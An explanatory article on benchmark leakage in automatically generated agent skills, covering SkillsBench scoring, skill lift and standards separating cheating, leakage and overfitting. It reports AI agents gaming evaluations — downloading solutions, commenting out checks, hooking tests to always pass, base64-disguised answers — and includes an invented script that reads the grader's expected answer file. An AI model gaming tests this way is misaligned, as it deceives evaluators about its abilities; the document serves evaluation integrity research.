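# Benchmark leakage in automatically generated agent skills

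## Agent skills, how they are generated and how they are scored

An agent skill, or skill package, is a folder of instructions and optional scripts that an AI agent loads when a task requires it. An agent here is a language model that works in a loop, reading files, running commands and using the results to decide what to do next. A skill teaches the agent how to do one kind of work, such as filling in PDF forms, without changing the model. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the format in 2025 and published it as an open standard that December.

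People can write skills by hand, but agents now write them too, often by turning the record of one successful attempt into instructions. Researchers then score the skill on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with automatic grading, and sometimes on the same task it came from. If the score goes up, the skill may contain know-how that works on similar tasks. It may also just contain the answer, or depend on details specific to the original attempt, such as a file path or a threshold. To tell these cases apart, researchers first need to know what is in the skill's folder and what the score measures.

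### What a skill package contains

Agent Skills' *Specification*, the standard's format document, requires only one file, SKILL.md. It opens with a short block of labelled fields, including a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024, which should cover what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow, in any format. Optional folders hold code (scripts/), longer documentation (references/), and templates and data files such as lookup tables (assets/). The standard recommends including examples of inputs and outputs. A skill would still be valid if its examples or tables contained answers to test questions.

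Agents load a skill in stages. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) illustrates this with a skill for PDF files. At startup the agent has only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). When a user wants a form filled in, the agent runs a command to read the PDF skill's SKILL.md, which should stay under 5,000 tokens. That file points to another, forms.md, which the agent opens only for form-filling. The skill also includes a Python script that lists the form fields in a PDF. The agent can run the script and use its output without reading the code.

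Skills are loaded in stages to save space in the model's context, the text it can take in at once. *MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that writes its own skills and estimates that a list of 100 skills takes up 5,000 to 10,000 tokens, against about 500,000 for all 100 in full. But staging makes scores harder to explain. An agent may never open an installed skill, so its instructions have no effect on the result. A skill's script can also affect the result without its contents ever appearing in the transcript of the run.

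### Three ways of generating a skill

A skill's generator is the agent or pipeline that writes or revises it. *MIND-Skill* (2026) sorts generation methods by how much task experience they use.

The quickest method is to have a model write the skill from a task description and its own knowledge. No person or agent has attempted the task yet, so the skill lacks whatever they would learn only by doing it.

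Distillation starts from a recorded attempt (the source run) at a particular task (the source task). The generator reads the record and turns it into general instructions. Anthropic recommends that users do this informally by asking Claude, while working with it on a task, to capture its successful approaches and common mistakes in a skill. *Trace2Skill* (2026) describes a more systematic pipeline that collects many runs, drafts edits from them in parallel, and merges the edits into one skill.

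Other generators revise the skill after trial use. *SkillGen* (2026) describes a pipeline that collects successful and failed runs and looks for patterns that distinguish them. The pipeline turns those patterns into candidate skills, tests each candidate on runs set aside for verification, refines it, and returns the candidate with the largest net effect.

*EvoHarnessBench* (September 2026) compares several ways of generating skills. Agents scored 16.9% without skills and 11.5% with skills written in one shot, though a "test-conditioned" variant, also written without experience, reached 17.6%. Skills distilled from raw runs raised the score to 20.0%, and skills revised in batches with feedback from a teacher raised it to 22.1%. But when agents revised skills on their own feedback after single episodes, the score fell to 12.8%. The gaps are only a few points on one benchmark, so the ordering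 is more informative than the exact sizes.

The methods that did best also bring the generator closest to the answers. A model writing from its own knowledge has no run to copy from, whereas a successful source run ends in an output that passed the test. If the generator gets feedback from the grading program, each round can reveal a little more about what that program accepts.

### How a benchmark scores a skill

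SkillsBench, the benchmark behind much of the evidence on skills, currently has 87 tasks in 8 domains. According to BenchFlow's *SkillsBench v1.1*, the page for the current release, each task is a folder with these parts:

- a prompt, which tells the agent what to produce;
- an environment, meaning the recipe for an isolated container with the task's files, plus the skills that go with the task;
- a reference solution, written by a person, which computes the answer and has to pass before any agent runs;
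- a verifier, the program that checks the agent's output and gives the score.

In one task, weighted-gdp-calc, the agent fills in an Excel workbook with lookups and weighted means, without using macros. When the agent finishes, the verifier extracts the computed values from the workbook and checks them against the expected outputs, which are the values it accepts as correct.

Scores range from 0 to 1. When Zhang and Long (2026) reanalysed 8,769 public SkillsBench runs in November for *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, they found that 96% scored exactly 0 or 1. The verifier checks only the final output files, so an agent that copied the weighted mean gets the same score as one that worked it out. SkillsBench prohibits skills that give away task-specific answers, but the verifier does not enforce this rule.

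To measure what skills add, SkillsBench uses a paired design. The same agent and model attempt each task with the skills available and again without them. The difference is the skill lift:

$$\Delta = r_1 - r_0$$

Here $r_0$ is the mean score without the skill and $r_1$ the mean score with it. Zhang and Long compute the lift for each pair of task and configuration, then average the results. A configuration is a model plus the harness, the software that runs the model as an agent. Lift is usually given in percentage points.

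The fourth version of the SkillsBench paper reports that human-written skills raise scores by an average of 16.6 points across 18 configurations. Zhang and Long used result files exported in June 2026 and found a gain of 17.6 points, from 26.5% to 44.1%. They traced part of that gain to grading rules that appear in the skills but not in the prompts.

Lift cannot be negative where the agent never passes without the skill, as in 921 of Zhang and Long's 1,531 combinations, or positive where the agent always passes without it, as in another 210. Each combination had at most three runs per condition, so a different result in a single run could move the lift by 33 points. The agent can also still have skills available in the no-skill condition. OpenHands, an open-source harness, comes with 48 skills, and they were on the agent's list in 4 of the 6 no-skill runs that the benchmark's maintainers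 checked.

Papers define skill lift differently. In *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* (2026), it is the average change across several measures, by default security, skill execution, efficiency and accuracy, while SkillsBench uses only the change in the verifier's score. *Evaluating Skills, Not Just Agents* also argues against using an empty folder as the baseline, because taking away the only skill removes both its content and any sign that there was a skill to find. It recommends leaving decoy skills in place instead.

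A SkillsBench score means little without the version and the task list, because the set of tasks varies. The 87 tasks are those in the fourth version of the paper and in release 1.1, which excludes 14 more packages that need credentials or do not work with the standard setup. Lin and colleagues count 94 tasks in the full benchmark. They tested 51 of them in the May 2026 version of their paper and 75 in the July version.

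### Equal lift from a method and from an answer

An invented example shows what lift does not measure. An agent has to total the amount owed, in euros, from a file of March invoices. The correct total is 48,216.50. Without a skill, the agent passes one run in five because it usually counts duplicate invoices twice, so $r_0 = 0.2$.

Skill A describes a method of dropping repeated invoice numbers, converting each amount at the exchange rate for its own date, and adding up the results. Skill B is a single line giving the total as 48,216.50. The agent passes all five runs with either skill, so $r_1 = 1.0$ and the lift is 80 points in both cases.

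Now replace the March invoices with April's, and suppose the agent still passes one run in five unaided.

| | Lift on March invoices | Lift on April invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Skill A (method) | 1.0 − 0.2 = +80 points | 1.0 − 0.2 = +80 points |
| Skill B (stored answer) | 1.0 − 0.2 = +80 points | 0.0 − 0.2 = −20 points |

With Skill B, the agent reports March's total for April and fails every time, so it would have done better with no skill. Running the March task five hundred times instead of five would not reveal this failure. Skill B is a clear case of leakage because it gives the agent information about the scored task that the test assumes the agent does not have.

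### Scoring a skill on the task it came from

The main experiment in *MUSE-Autoskill* resembles the March half of that example. In the July 2026 version, Lin and colleagues ran their agent, MUSE, with GPT-5.5 on 75 SkillsBench tasks. The protocol has two phases.

1. The agent attempts each task without skills. If this yields a usable successful run, the agent distils that one run into a SKILL.md file, with scripts if needed.
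2. The same agent gets the new skill and attempts the same task again, five times, each time in a fresh container.

Phase 1 produced usable skills for 47 of the 75 tasks. The other 28 count as zero in the score for self-created skills.

| MUSE with GPT-5.5 | Without skills | Human-written skills | Self-created skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 tasks with a self-created skill | 74.9% | 81.2% | 85.2% |
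| All 75 tasks | 47.0% | 59.7% | 53.4% |

On the 47 tasks, the agent's own skills beat the human-written ones. Without skills, the agent scored 74.9% on these tasks and 47.0% on all 75, which means it scored essentially zero on the other 28. The whole lift from self-created skills, 6.5 points over the 75 tasks, therefore comes from tasks the agent could already solve about three times in four. By the same calculation, the agent scored roughly 24% on the other 28 tasks with human-written skills. Those skills helped it do tasks it could not otherwise do, whereas a skill distilled from the agent's own success cannot do so, at least on its source task, because the agent has already solved that task.

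Leakage is possible because the generator writes the skill from a successful run, which contains an accepted output, and the agent must produce the same output again in Phase 2. Lin and colleagues report that they fed no ground truth for the task into the skills and found no hard-coded expected outputs when they inspected the packages by hand. This is evidence against the crudest kind of leak, but they concede that re-scoring on the same task "may overstate within-task gains". Even a skill that stores no answer can help the agent repeat steps that worked once, with the same files and commands, and the score cannot distinguish this from a method that would work on new data.

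Lin and colleagues also gave MUSE's skills to a different agent, Hermes. Hermes's score on the 47 tasks rose from 59.0% to 82.8%, well above the 64.3% it reached with human-written skills. This is good evidence that the benefit comes from the skill files rather than MUSE's own machinery. But the tasks were the same ones, and a stored answer would transfer between agents just as well as a method. They also tested MUSE on SkillLearnBench, a separate benchmark with 100 task instances, where self-created skills raised its score from 43% to 48%. With one run per instance, that is a difference of five passes, which could easily be chance.

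Other researchers avoid the problem by scoring on different tasks. *Trace2Skill* generates skills only from runs on one set of tasks and scores them only on a second set with no overlap, so an answer copied from a source run doesn't raise the score unless a test task shares that answer.

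## Cheating, leakage and overfitting told apart

Leakage, cheating and overfitting are three different faults, and a skill can have one of them without the others.

- Leakage is information about the scored task instance that reaches the agent through the skill and that the test assumes the agent lacks.
- Cheating is passing by supplying or looking up the answer, or by recognising the test, instead of doing the task.
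- Overfitting is reliance on features of the source task that other tasks of the same kind do not share.

The one-line skill that gives March's invoice total as 48,216.50 involves cheating, leakage and overfitting all at once, so it is a poor guide to harder cases, where the faults can occur separately. A skill can leak a formatting rule that appears only in the verifier's code while the agent still does all the arithmetic. An agent with a faultless skill can cheat by finding the solution online. A skill can overfit even if its generator never saw anything off limits.

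### Two questions that separate the cases

To tell cheating, leakage and overfitting apart, we ask whether the generator or agent was entitled to the information or access that produced the gain, and whether the gain disappears when the task instance changes. Neither answer determines the other, so there are four combinations.

| | Gain survives on a changed task | Gain disappears on a changed task |
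|---|---|---|
| Entitled | Know-how: a method for dropping duplicate invoices | Overfitting: a rule for one kind of form, applied to another |
| Not entitled | A grading rule copied from the verifier's code | A stored answer: March's total |

A skill benchmark is supposed to measure know-how from permitted sources. *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that learns on one version of a task and is scored on another, with different data and file names. In a task about anonymising papers, the first draft of the skill described the right approach but left out a script for inspecting PDFs. With the script included, the pass rate rose from 20% to 100%.

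The same generator also produced a clear example of overfitting without leakage. It learned to fill in forms from a medical intake form and reasonably concluded that an agent should fill in only the fields that the case description mentions. That rule was wrong for the scored task, which used a California small-claims form with boxes that the agent must tick "no" even when the description doesn't mention them. An agent passed all four runs without the skill and none of five with it. With the skill, the agent still met 43 of the verifier's 47 checks, so most of what the skill taught about PDF forms did carry over.

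The familiar bad case is an agent that stores the benchmark's answers. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, removed an agent called OB-1 from its leaderboard because its makers had put encrypted solutions inside the program. Those solutions would not help the agent with any other task.

A gain can also carry over to new tasks and still be illegitimate. Suppose the invoice generator opens the verifier's code and learns that it accepts totals only with a decimal comma, a rule missing from the prompt. The rule holds for April as well as March, so the score stays up on both, and testing the skill on new months would not expose the leak. *Every Model Cheats* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a Berkeley group built an agent that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, by installing a hook that made every test report a pass, whatever the bug.

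The two questions also need different evidence. A file path in SKILL.md looks the same whether the generator took it from the prompt or from the verifier's code, so judging whether the generator was entitled to it requires the record of the generator's run as well as the finished skill. Whether the skill works on changed tasks depends on what changes. If April's invoices arrive in the same folder under the same file name, a fixed path will still work.

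### Three written standards

Three papers from 2026 set out what a skill may contain. They agree about answers and disagree about file names, paths and numbers.

*SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has the strictest rule: the skills that come with the benchmark must not contain task-specific file names, paths, identifiers, constants, values from the task specification, references to test cases, expected outputs, or the exact commands that solve a task. An AI agent checks each submission for such content and rejects violations before human review. The benchmark compares paired runs with and without a skill. If the skill contains the route to one task's answer, the run with the skill no longer measures reusable guidance, and the skill becomes "a hidden answer key".

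Contributors must also write their skills independently of the benchmark, so a skill distilled from a run on a benchmark task breaks this rule regardless of its content.

*SKILLREVISE* (2026) could not adopt such a rule, because its method depends on exposure to the task. It starts with a model-written skill, then runs it, diagnoses the failure from the verifier's feedback, and edits the skill, for up to three rounds. Its standard therefore lets the model use the task's paths, values and error messages during the repair, but the retained skill has to turn them into steps for discovering or validating such things on the next task.

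In one of the paper's cases, a web-performance task, a checkout page took 916 milliseconds and the verifier allowed at most 800. The revised skill, which passed, includes an instruction to find the project's timing thresholds before editing anything, and the published excerpt doesn't mention the 800-millisecond limit.

Lin and colleagues are the most permissive. They audited MUSE's skills for three signs of cheating: hardcoding the verifier's expected outputs, branching on task identifiers, and reading ground-truth files. They found none of these, but they did find fixed file names, directory paths and numerical ranges from the source run. They concluded that these "do not constitute cheating" but may limit generalisation.

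| Content of the skill | Li and colleagues | *SKILLREVISE* | Lin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected output | Forbidden | Rejected | Cheating |
| Task identifier | Forbidden | Rejected | Cheating if the skill branches on it |
| File name or path | Forbidden | Rejected as fixed text; allowed as an instruction to find the file | Limits generalisation |
| Number from the source run | Forbidden | Rejected as a constant; allowed as something to check at run time | Limits generalisation |
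| Exact commands that solve the task | Forbidden | Rejected | Not covered |

A skill might contain the line "read /data/invoices_march.csv". Li and colleagues would reject it. Under *SKILLREVISE*'s standard, the skill's author would rewrite the line as "find the invoice file that the task names". Lin and colleagues would keep the line and note the limitation.

The standards differ partly because they serve different purposes. Li and colleagues are building the measuring instrument, so they can discard a borderline skill. Lin and colleagues were describing skills that already existed.

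An outright ban on names also excludes general ones, such as package.json, which has the same name in every JavaScript project. Zhang and colleagues handle this better in *SkillEvolver*. Their generator marks each concrete value from the training task as invariant (the same for every task of that kind) or parametric (varying between tasks). For each parametric value, at least one trial strategy must work out the value at run time instead of copying it.

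The weakness in *SKILLREVISE*'s standard is that it partly regulates wording. "Check that the total lies between 48,000 and 48,500" is worded as a validation step, but it reveals March's answer to within about 1%. An auditor who looked only at the wording would allow it, although the paper's separate bans on target values and "magic thresholds" should rule it out.

Even if a skill's wording is clean, its score on the task used to revise it may be misleading. *SKILLREVISE* runs each revised skill on the task that supplied the feedback, stops when one passes, and keeps the best version. With GPT-5.5, this raised the number of SkillsBench tasks solved from 31 to 53 out of 86. When the model got the same kind of feedback and could rewrite the skill freely three times, but had none of the method's other components, it solved only 33, so extra attempts alone don't explain the gain. But choosing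 the best version is one of those components, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain would carry over to a task that wasn't used to make that choice.

### Whether a fixed path is cheating

The verdict on MUSE matters beyond one paper, because fixed names and numbers are what a generator tends to pick up when it has only one successful run to learn from. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

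1. A skill cheats if it supplies the expected output, recognises the task or reads the ground truth.
2. MUSE's skills do none of these.
3. Some of them contain file names, paths and numerical ranges from the source run.
4. Such details don't supply the answer, so the agent still has to do the task.
5. The harm they do is on other inputs, where the details may be wrong.
6. They are therefore a limit on generalisation and not cheating.

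The first premise is a reasonable but narrow choice of definition. It leaves out a script that replays the exact commands of the source run, which contains no expected output, recognises nothing and opens no ground-truth file, yet produces the accepted answer without any new work. Li and colleagues ban this kind of replay. The second premise is a factual claim whose reliability depends on how thoroughly the auditors looked, and nobody disputes the third.

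The fourth premise holds for most paths and file names, but it can fail for numbers. Knowing where the invoices are doesn't tell an agent what they add up to. In the SkillsBench task adaptive-cruise-control, however, the agent has to design a speed controller that meets limits on overshoot, steady-state error and rise time, and much of the work is choosing the controller's gains. According to Lin and colleagues, the skill that MUSE wrote for this task contains heuristics for tuning the gains, and the task's pass rate went from 40% to 100%. If the skill had stored the gains themselves, it would have contained only "numbers from the source run" and would still have supplied most of the answer. An auditor therefore has to check what each number does in the task before classing it as harmless.

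The problem with the verdict is its fifth premise. On the source task, the recorded path exists and the recorded range fits, so the score reflects any help from these details but cannot reflect most of the harm. A fixed path raises a same-task score just as a stored answer does. The harm is also not entirely confined to other inputs. In the hvac-control task, a procedure carried over from the source run lowered the score on the source task itself.

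The best reply goes back to the fourth premise. With a stored answer, an agent can pass a task that it has no ability to do. With a path, it can't. A variation on the invoice example puts numbers on this. Suppose the folder now holds two invoice files, an old one and a corrected one. Let $p$ be the chance that the agent picks the right file unaided, and $q$ the chance that it computes the right total once it has that file. Without a skill it passes with probability $pq$. A skill that names the right file raises this to $q$, and a skill that contains the total raises it to 1. The two lifts are

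$$\Delta_{\text{path}} = q - pq = q(1-p), \qquad \Delta_{\text{answer}} = 1 - pq.$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.4$, the agent passes 20% of the time unaided. The path adds 20 points and the answer adds 80. If the agent cannot do the sum ($q = 0$), the path adds nothing and the answer adds 100 points.

This difference justifies keeping the word "cheating" for the stored answer, but it protects the score only where the agent is weak. MUSE was already strong on these tasks, passing 74.9% of runs without skills and 85.2% with its own. If the agent chose a wrong file, format or parameter in about 12% of its unaided runs, and the skills corrected nothing else, then $p$ is about 0.88, $q$ is 0.852, and fixed details alone would account for the entire rise.

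That calculation is not evidence that it happened. Lin and colleagues describe skills that contain a good deal of real procedure, such as formula patterns for spreadsheets and a step that recomputes the results from the source data. MUSE's median time per run fell from 729 to 435 seconds with its own skills, but this doesn't settle the matter, because a skill would save time whether it spared the agent a search for the right method or for the right folder.

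The classification mostly holds, except for numbers that effectively serve as answers. An auditor who reports "no cheating found" has ruled out stored answers but has not established how much of the score improvement depends on the source task.

### Reading the answers to a training task

All three standards concern what a skill contains. Zhang and colleagues instead distinguish between training tasks and the task used for scoring. They argue that a generator may read the test specifications and even the reference solutions for a training task, just as a supervised learner reads the labels on its training data. In their view, the skill must not contain the answers to the scored task.

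They enforce this in two ways. A separate pipeline makes a training version of each SkillsBench task, with different data and file names and sometimes from a different subfield, and the generator works only on that version. If the generator copies a file name from it into the skill, the agent will look for a file that the scored task doesn't have. A software guard also blocks every attempt to open a file outside the generator's own workspace, which keeps the scored task, its tests and its human-written skill out of reach.

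With Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, skills generated this way scored 56.9% on 83 SkillsBench tasks, against 43.6% for human-written skills and 29.9% for no skill. For one of the comparison methods, Zhang and colleagues adapted Anthropic's skill-writing tool so that part of it read the training task in full, including the tests and the reference solution. The skills it produced scored only 33.9% on the held-out tasks. This gives some support to the argument about training labels, since seeing the answers to one task evidently does little to raise the score on another.

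The analogy with supervised learning is imperfect, though. The training version keeps the format of the test specification and the shape of the expected output. If the verifier enforces a rule that the prompt omits, the generator can learn that rule from the training tests, and it will probably apply to the scored task as well. This would be fine in ordinary supervised learning, where labels are meant to convey the grading criteria, but skill lift is measured against an agent that had no skill and never saw the rule. Holding out the instance removes the effect of stored answers and most fixed paths from the lift, but not the effect of anything the two verifiers share.

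Zhang and colleagues use held-out scores and also have a separate agent session audit each draft. If the audit finds a hardcoded file name, field name or value from the training task, it counts as a critical defect and the draft must be revised again. Their approach to fixed names is therefore much closer to Li and colleagues' than to Lin and colleagues', even though they let the generator read far more.

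### Definitions from Terminal-Bench and CAISI

Organisations that run evaluations for others have had to define cheating too, and they draw the lines in different places.

Terminal-Bench distinguishes reward hacking from cheating by whether the model or the submitter is responsible. The notice on its 2.0 leaderboard defines reward hacking as a model exploiting a loophole to pass a task without showing the ability the task was meant to measure. Most often the agent finds the solution on the internet, and the penalty is a score of zero for that run. In cheating, the submitter alters the benchmark in a way that gives the agent an advantage or task-specific information, and the team takes down the whole submission. A collection of 1,000 labelled Terminal-Bench 2 runs on Harbor, a hub for agent evaluations, uses the same division, with 469 examples of cheating built into the software around the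 model and 373 of reward hacking on the task. The collection is meant for testing automatic judges, so these counts don't measure how common either fault is.

This distinction is hard to apply to generated skills. The agent ForgeCode began its runs by writing AGENTS.md, an instruction file much like a SKILL.md. In several runs it downloaded the solution and put it in the file. Terminal-Bench scored those runs zero, its penalty for reward hacking. If ForgeCode's makers had shipped the same file with the agent, it would have met the definition of cheating. A skill that a researcher distils from one run and installs for the next falls between the two, because a model wrote the file but a person supplied it. A literal reading of "task-specific information" would even include the fixed paths that Lin and colleagues excuse.

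The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards institute NIST, classifies cheating by what the agent exploited. Its late-2025 overview, *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* by Hamin and Edelman, defines cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator has implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. The overview divides cheating into solution contamination, where the agent obtains information that improperly reveals the solution, and grader gaming, where it exploits a flaw in the automatic scoring.

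CAISI's fuller definition of solution contamination is the most useful one for skills. The information the agent uses has to go beyond what the evaluator intended and beyond what would be available in the real setting the evaluation imitates. A programmer fixing a bug cannot look up how someone will fix it next month, so an agent that downloads a later version of the code has contaminated its solution. The leak can also be in the test environment. CAISI once found that agents had discovered a solution accidentally left in a configuration file.

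This definition treats a stored answer the same way whether a person or a model put it in the skill. Whether it allows a fixed path depends on the setting the benchmark represents. A company that produces the same report every month from the same folder would already have the path, so a skill can legitimately record it. Somebody who downloads the skill for use on another computer would not have that path. A stored answer such as March's total is unavailable in both settings until someone has calculated it. This is a better defence of source-run details than Lin and colleagues' own, but it works only if the authors say which setting they mean and that setting involves new data.

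The choice of definition also affects how much cheating an auditor counts. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges in which the agent must find a secret string, CAISI judged that the agent had used solutions found online in at least 0.3% of its logs. *Every Model Cheats* cites an April 2026 audit in which Stein, Brown and colleagues put the figure at 3.4%, but they counted only successful runs (16 of 464) and included agents that overwrote tests, which CAISI would class as grader gaming. The models may have differed as well, so the two percentages are weak evidence of whether cheating became more common.

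### Whether intent matters when a model is the author

"Cheating" usually means something deliberate, and it is often unclear whether anything in a generated skill was deliberate. A generator that has just passed a task may copy the total into a section headed "Example output" because skills often have such a section.

Whether an agent knew it was breaking a rule makes no difference to measurement. NIST's background page says that what counts is whether a solution violates the evaluator's intent, and it does not consider whether the model understood that it was breaking an implicit rule. *The Meta-Agent Challenge* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write other agents, takes a similar approach in its instructions to the auditing model. It classifies a table that maps problem numbers to answers as a critical violation, along with reading a bundled data file that "turns out to contain ground-truth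 answers", which an agent can do without knowing the answers are there.

Intent does matter in deciding how to treat whoever caused the leak. The company QuantFlow uploaded the folder of tests for each task along with its agent, and it says that this was an accident. Terminal-Bench removed the entry, then invited the company to submit again. The score was invalid whether or not the upload was deliberate, so the explanation affected only how the organisers treated the company. The same applies to models. The auditing instructions in *The Meta-Agent Challenge* also list answers disguised in encodings such as base64, which makes text look like gibberish. A disguised answer could produce the same lift as a careless example, but it should worry anyone who plans to use that generator again, because it looks like an attempt to get past an auditor.

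The older form of the problem arose in automated program repair and involved no intent to cheat. A repair tool searches for changes to faulty code until the tests pass. Early tools changed the code more or less at random and kept whatever passed the tests. Some of the resulting patches passed every available test by deleting the feature that caused the failure. Researchers called this overfitting to the test suite, and they checked for it by running the patch on tests that the tool had not used.

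Language models now do the same thing. CAISI describes a run in which OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an internal check fail. The issue description suggested removing duplicate entries from the data, but the model commented out the check instead, and its solution passed. CAISI found o4-mini passing in this general way on 5 of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks. It calls the behaviour "test overfitting" and classes it as grader gaming, a form of cheating, although a random search that deleted the same line would have produced the same useless patch without being accused of cheating.

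## Stored answers and ground-truth files

The written standards for skills differ on paths and numbers, but they all prohibit skills that supply the expected output. Such a skill may contain the answer itself, or an instruction or script that fetches it during the scored run.

### A stored answer and a fetched one

Both of the following snippets are invented. They belong to skills for the March invoices, whose correct total is 48,216.50 euros. This one is part of a SKILL.md file:

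```text
INVENTED EXAMPLE: stored answer

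## Example output
The reconciled total is 48216.50 EUR.
Write the total to total.txt.
```

This one is a script in a skill's scripts/ folder:

```python
# INVENTED EXAMPLE: answer fetched at run time
import json
with open("/tests/expected.json") as f:
    answer = json.load(f)["total"]
with open("total.txt", "w") as f:
    f.write(str(answer))
```

Neither skill adds up any invoices, and both produce the same lift on the March task. In April the stored total fails, but the script still passes if April's expected output is in the same place, because it copies whatever total it finds there. Testing on new data therefore catches a stored answer but can miss a script that reads the ground-truth file. Searching the skill for "48216.50" finds the stored answer but misses the script.

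The answer may also be online. NIST reports that Scale AI, a company that evaluates models, found models using search tools to look up benchmark answers. When Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, the site that hosted many of those benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%. A skill could make such lookups routine by including a single web address. Terminal-Bench dropped two tasks from version 4.0 because their solutions were public.

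Some generators search the web by design. *OpenSkill* (2026) describes a pipeline that researches each task online before writing a skill for it. The pipeline deletes the benchmark's name from every query so that the search engine can't match the benchmark's own pages, but a solution posted elsewhere could still match the wording of the task.

### How an answer reaches the generator

The most direct route to leakage is reading the tests or the reference solution. *SkillBuffBench* (November 2026), which measures what skills contribute, hides the reference solution, the expected values derived from it and the verifier from the agent. Other systems deliberately provide the answers. *CoEvoSkills* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the generator EvoSkill gets the ground-truth answers to help it diagnose failures.

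A generator that reads an answer does not necessarily store it in the skill it writes. One of the skills published in *EvoSkill* (2026) checks numbers taken from US Treasury tables. It guards against reading a neighbouring cell or picking a measure with a similar name, and it would be useful on any such table. However, the paper presents this skill as an illustration, so it is weak evidence about the rest of the library.

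Error messages can also leak answers, though less obviously. If a test compares the agent's total with the correct value of 48,216.50 and the comparison fails, common test software prints both numbers. A generator that reads the message to diagnose the failure therefore also sees the correct answer.

In one case from *SKILLREVISE*, the agent had to update a spreadsheet embedded in a presentation. The verifier reported that an unrelated exchange rate had changed from 0.127 to NaN, the marker for an invalid number. This message included a correct value, but the value was already in the agent's input file. The revised skill contained the useful precaution of recording all the cells before editing and comparing them afterwards.

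A manual check of sampled skills from *SKILLREVISE* found no direct answer leakage. However, the method's failure records list hardcoding or overfitting as the main fault in 2 of 122 revisions made with GPT-5.5 on SkillsBench, and as a secondary fault in 10. The manual check covered only skills that the method kept, and *SKILLREVISE* acknowledges that rejected drafts may have contained leaks.

Answers can also come from cached results, the files left over from an earlier evaluation. These files often record the expected output next to the actual output to help people find errors. If the generator or agent can open them, they work as an answer key.

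Leakage through a successful source run is the hardest kind to prevent, because it requires no access to the verifier. If an agent works out March's total honestly, the total appears in the record of the run, where the generator reads it. None of this is a leak until the generator copies the total into a skill and a researcher scores that skill on the March task. Hiding the verdict from the generator doesn't help much if the generator receives only successful runs, since that selection already implies that the output was correct.

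Terminal-Bench removed the agent OB-1 for storing solutions. Monk Z (2026), in *How to Achieve #1 on Terminal Bench*, describes unpacking the program in March and finding recordings of successful runs for 48 tasks, one per task. One task is to recover a deleted 23-character password, and its recording includes the password. OB-1's makers had added an instruction to the system prompt for the agent to read the recording at the start and use it as guidance. Monk Z develops a competing agent and so has a stake in the story, but Terminal-Bench's own notice confirms that OB-1 stored solutions.

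OB-1 also came with eight skills in SKILL.md format. One contains a recommended attack string for a task in which the agent must get past a web-page filter, which is effectively a stored answer. Another is a general guide to the programming game Core War, which Monk Z acknowledges is well written.

Excluding successful runs would close the route, but it would also discard much of the material agents learn best from. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (October 2026), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-27B agents that learned only from failed runs with agents that learned only from successful ones. Learning from successes brought larger gains on tasks the agents had not seen, so stored answers can't explain the difference. The comparison is imperfect because the two groups learned from different sets of tasks, but it suggests that the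 records most likely to contain an answer are also the best source of reusable know-how.

### How much feedback gives away

Information theory provides a way to compare kinds of feedback. Suppose the generator knows only that the total is a whole number of cents below 100,000 euros. That leaves 10 million possibilities, and picking out one of them takes

$$\log_2 10^7 \approx 23.3 \text{ bits.}$$

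A pass-or-fail verdict on an attempt that passes with probability $p$ carries, on average,

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p) \text{ bits.}$$

A pass/fail result reveals at most one bit on average, and only when passing and failing are equally likely. For a blind guess, with $p = 10^{-7}$, it reveals about 0.0000025 bits. A generator that tried totals one after another would need about five million attempts on average. If the verifier reported "too high" or "too low" instead, 24 attempts would be enough. A message such as "expected 48216.50, got 47903.10" reveals all 23.3 bits needed to identify the total.

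However, the one-bit limit does not stop an agent from confirming a full answer. If an agent that tries to do the sum passes one run in five, a verdict carries about 0.72 bits on average, but a pass confirms the entire total. This is possible because the agent's own work supplied most of the information. Restricting feedback to pass or fail therefore blocks leaks through error messages but not through source runs.

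Zhang, Fan and colleagues use this kind of restricted feedback. A second model, which can't see the hidden tests, writes its own checks from the task's instructions, its input files and the agent's output. It uses them to give the generator detailed criticism. Once the skill passes these checks, the hidden tests run and return only a pass or a fail. The generator gets at most five of these results, and the process stops at the first pass, so there are only six possible outcomes, which carry at most 2.6 bits of information.

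If no version passes completely, the system also uses the hidden score to keep the highest-scoring one. The generator never sees the score, so this selection can't reveal a total to the generator, but it can favour a skill that happens to suit the scored task.

Other systems set different limits on feedback. *Self-Evolving Skills via Surrogate-Guided Solve-and-Reproduce* (2026) describes reSolve, which also uses a model that does not see the hidden tests to write checks, such as whether the output file exists and whether its numbers are physically reasonable. The generator receives descriptions of the failed checks but no diagnostics from the hidden grader. A separate chip-design system, also named *Trace2Skill*, lets the agent request a limited number of verifier trial runs. It returns filtered feedback on how the design behaves but withholds the reference solution and the raw test logs.

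| Feedback after a failed attempt | Invoice example | What it reveals about the total | System |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks written without the hidden tests | "total.txt is missing" | Nothing beyond the prompt and accessible files | reSolve |
| Pass or fail | "fail" | At most one bit | CoEvoSkills |
| Filtered verifier feedback | "format correct, total wrong" | Depends on the filter | Trace2Skill for chip design |
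| Failed assertion | "expected 48216.50, got 47903.10" | Everything | SKILLREVISE, if the verifier prints it |
| Reference answer | "48216.50" | Everything | EvoSkill, according to Zhang, Fan and colleagues |

Generators can do well without detailed feedback. In April 2026 Zhang, Fan and colleagues reported a pass rate of 71.1% on SkillsBench, 40.5 points above the rate without skills. *OpenSkill*, from June, reports a rise from 25.5% to 43.6% with Claude Opus 4.6. It describes the hidden tests slightly inconsistently. The paper says they never run while the pipeline is creating a skill, but also that a single pass-or-fail bit from them can prompt the checking model to write deeper tests. One bit can't reveal a total, so the inconsistency matters little for stored answers. Both systems also score each skill on the task it was developed for, which is a more serious limitation.

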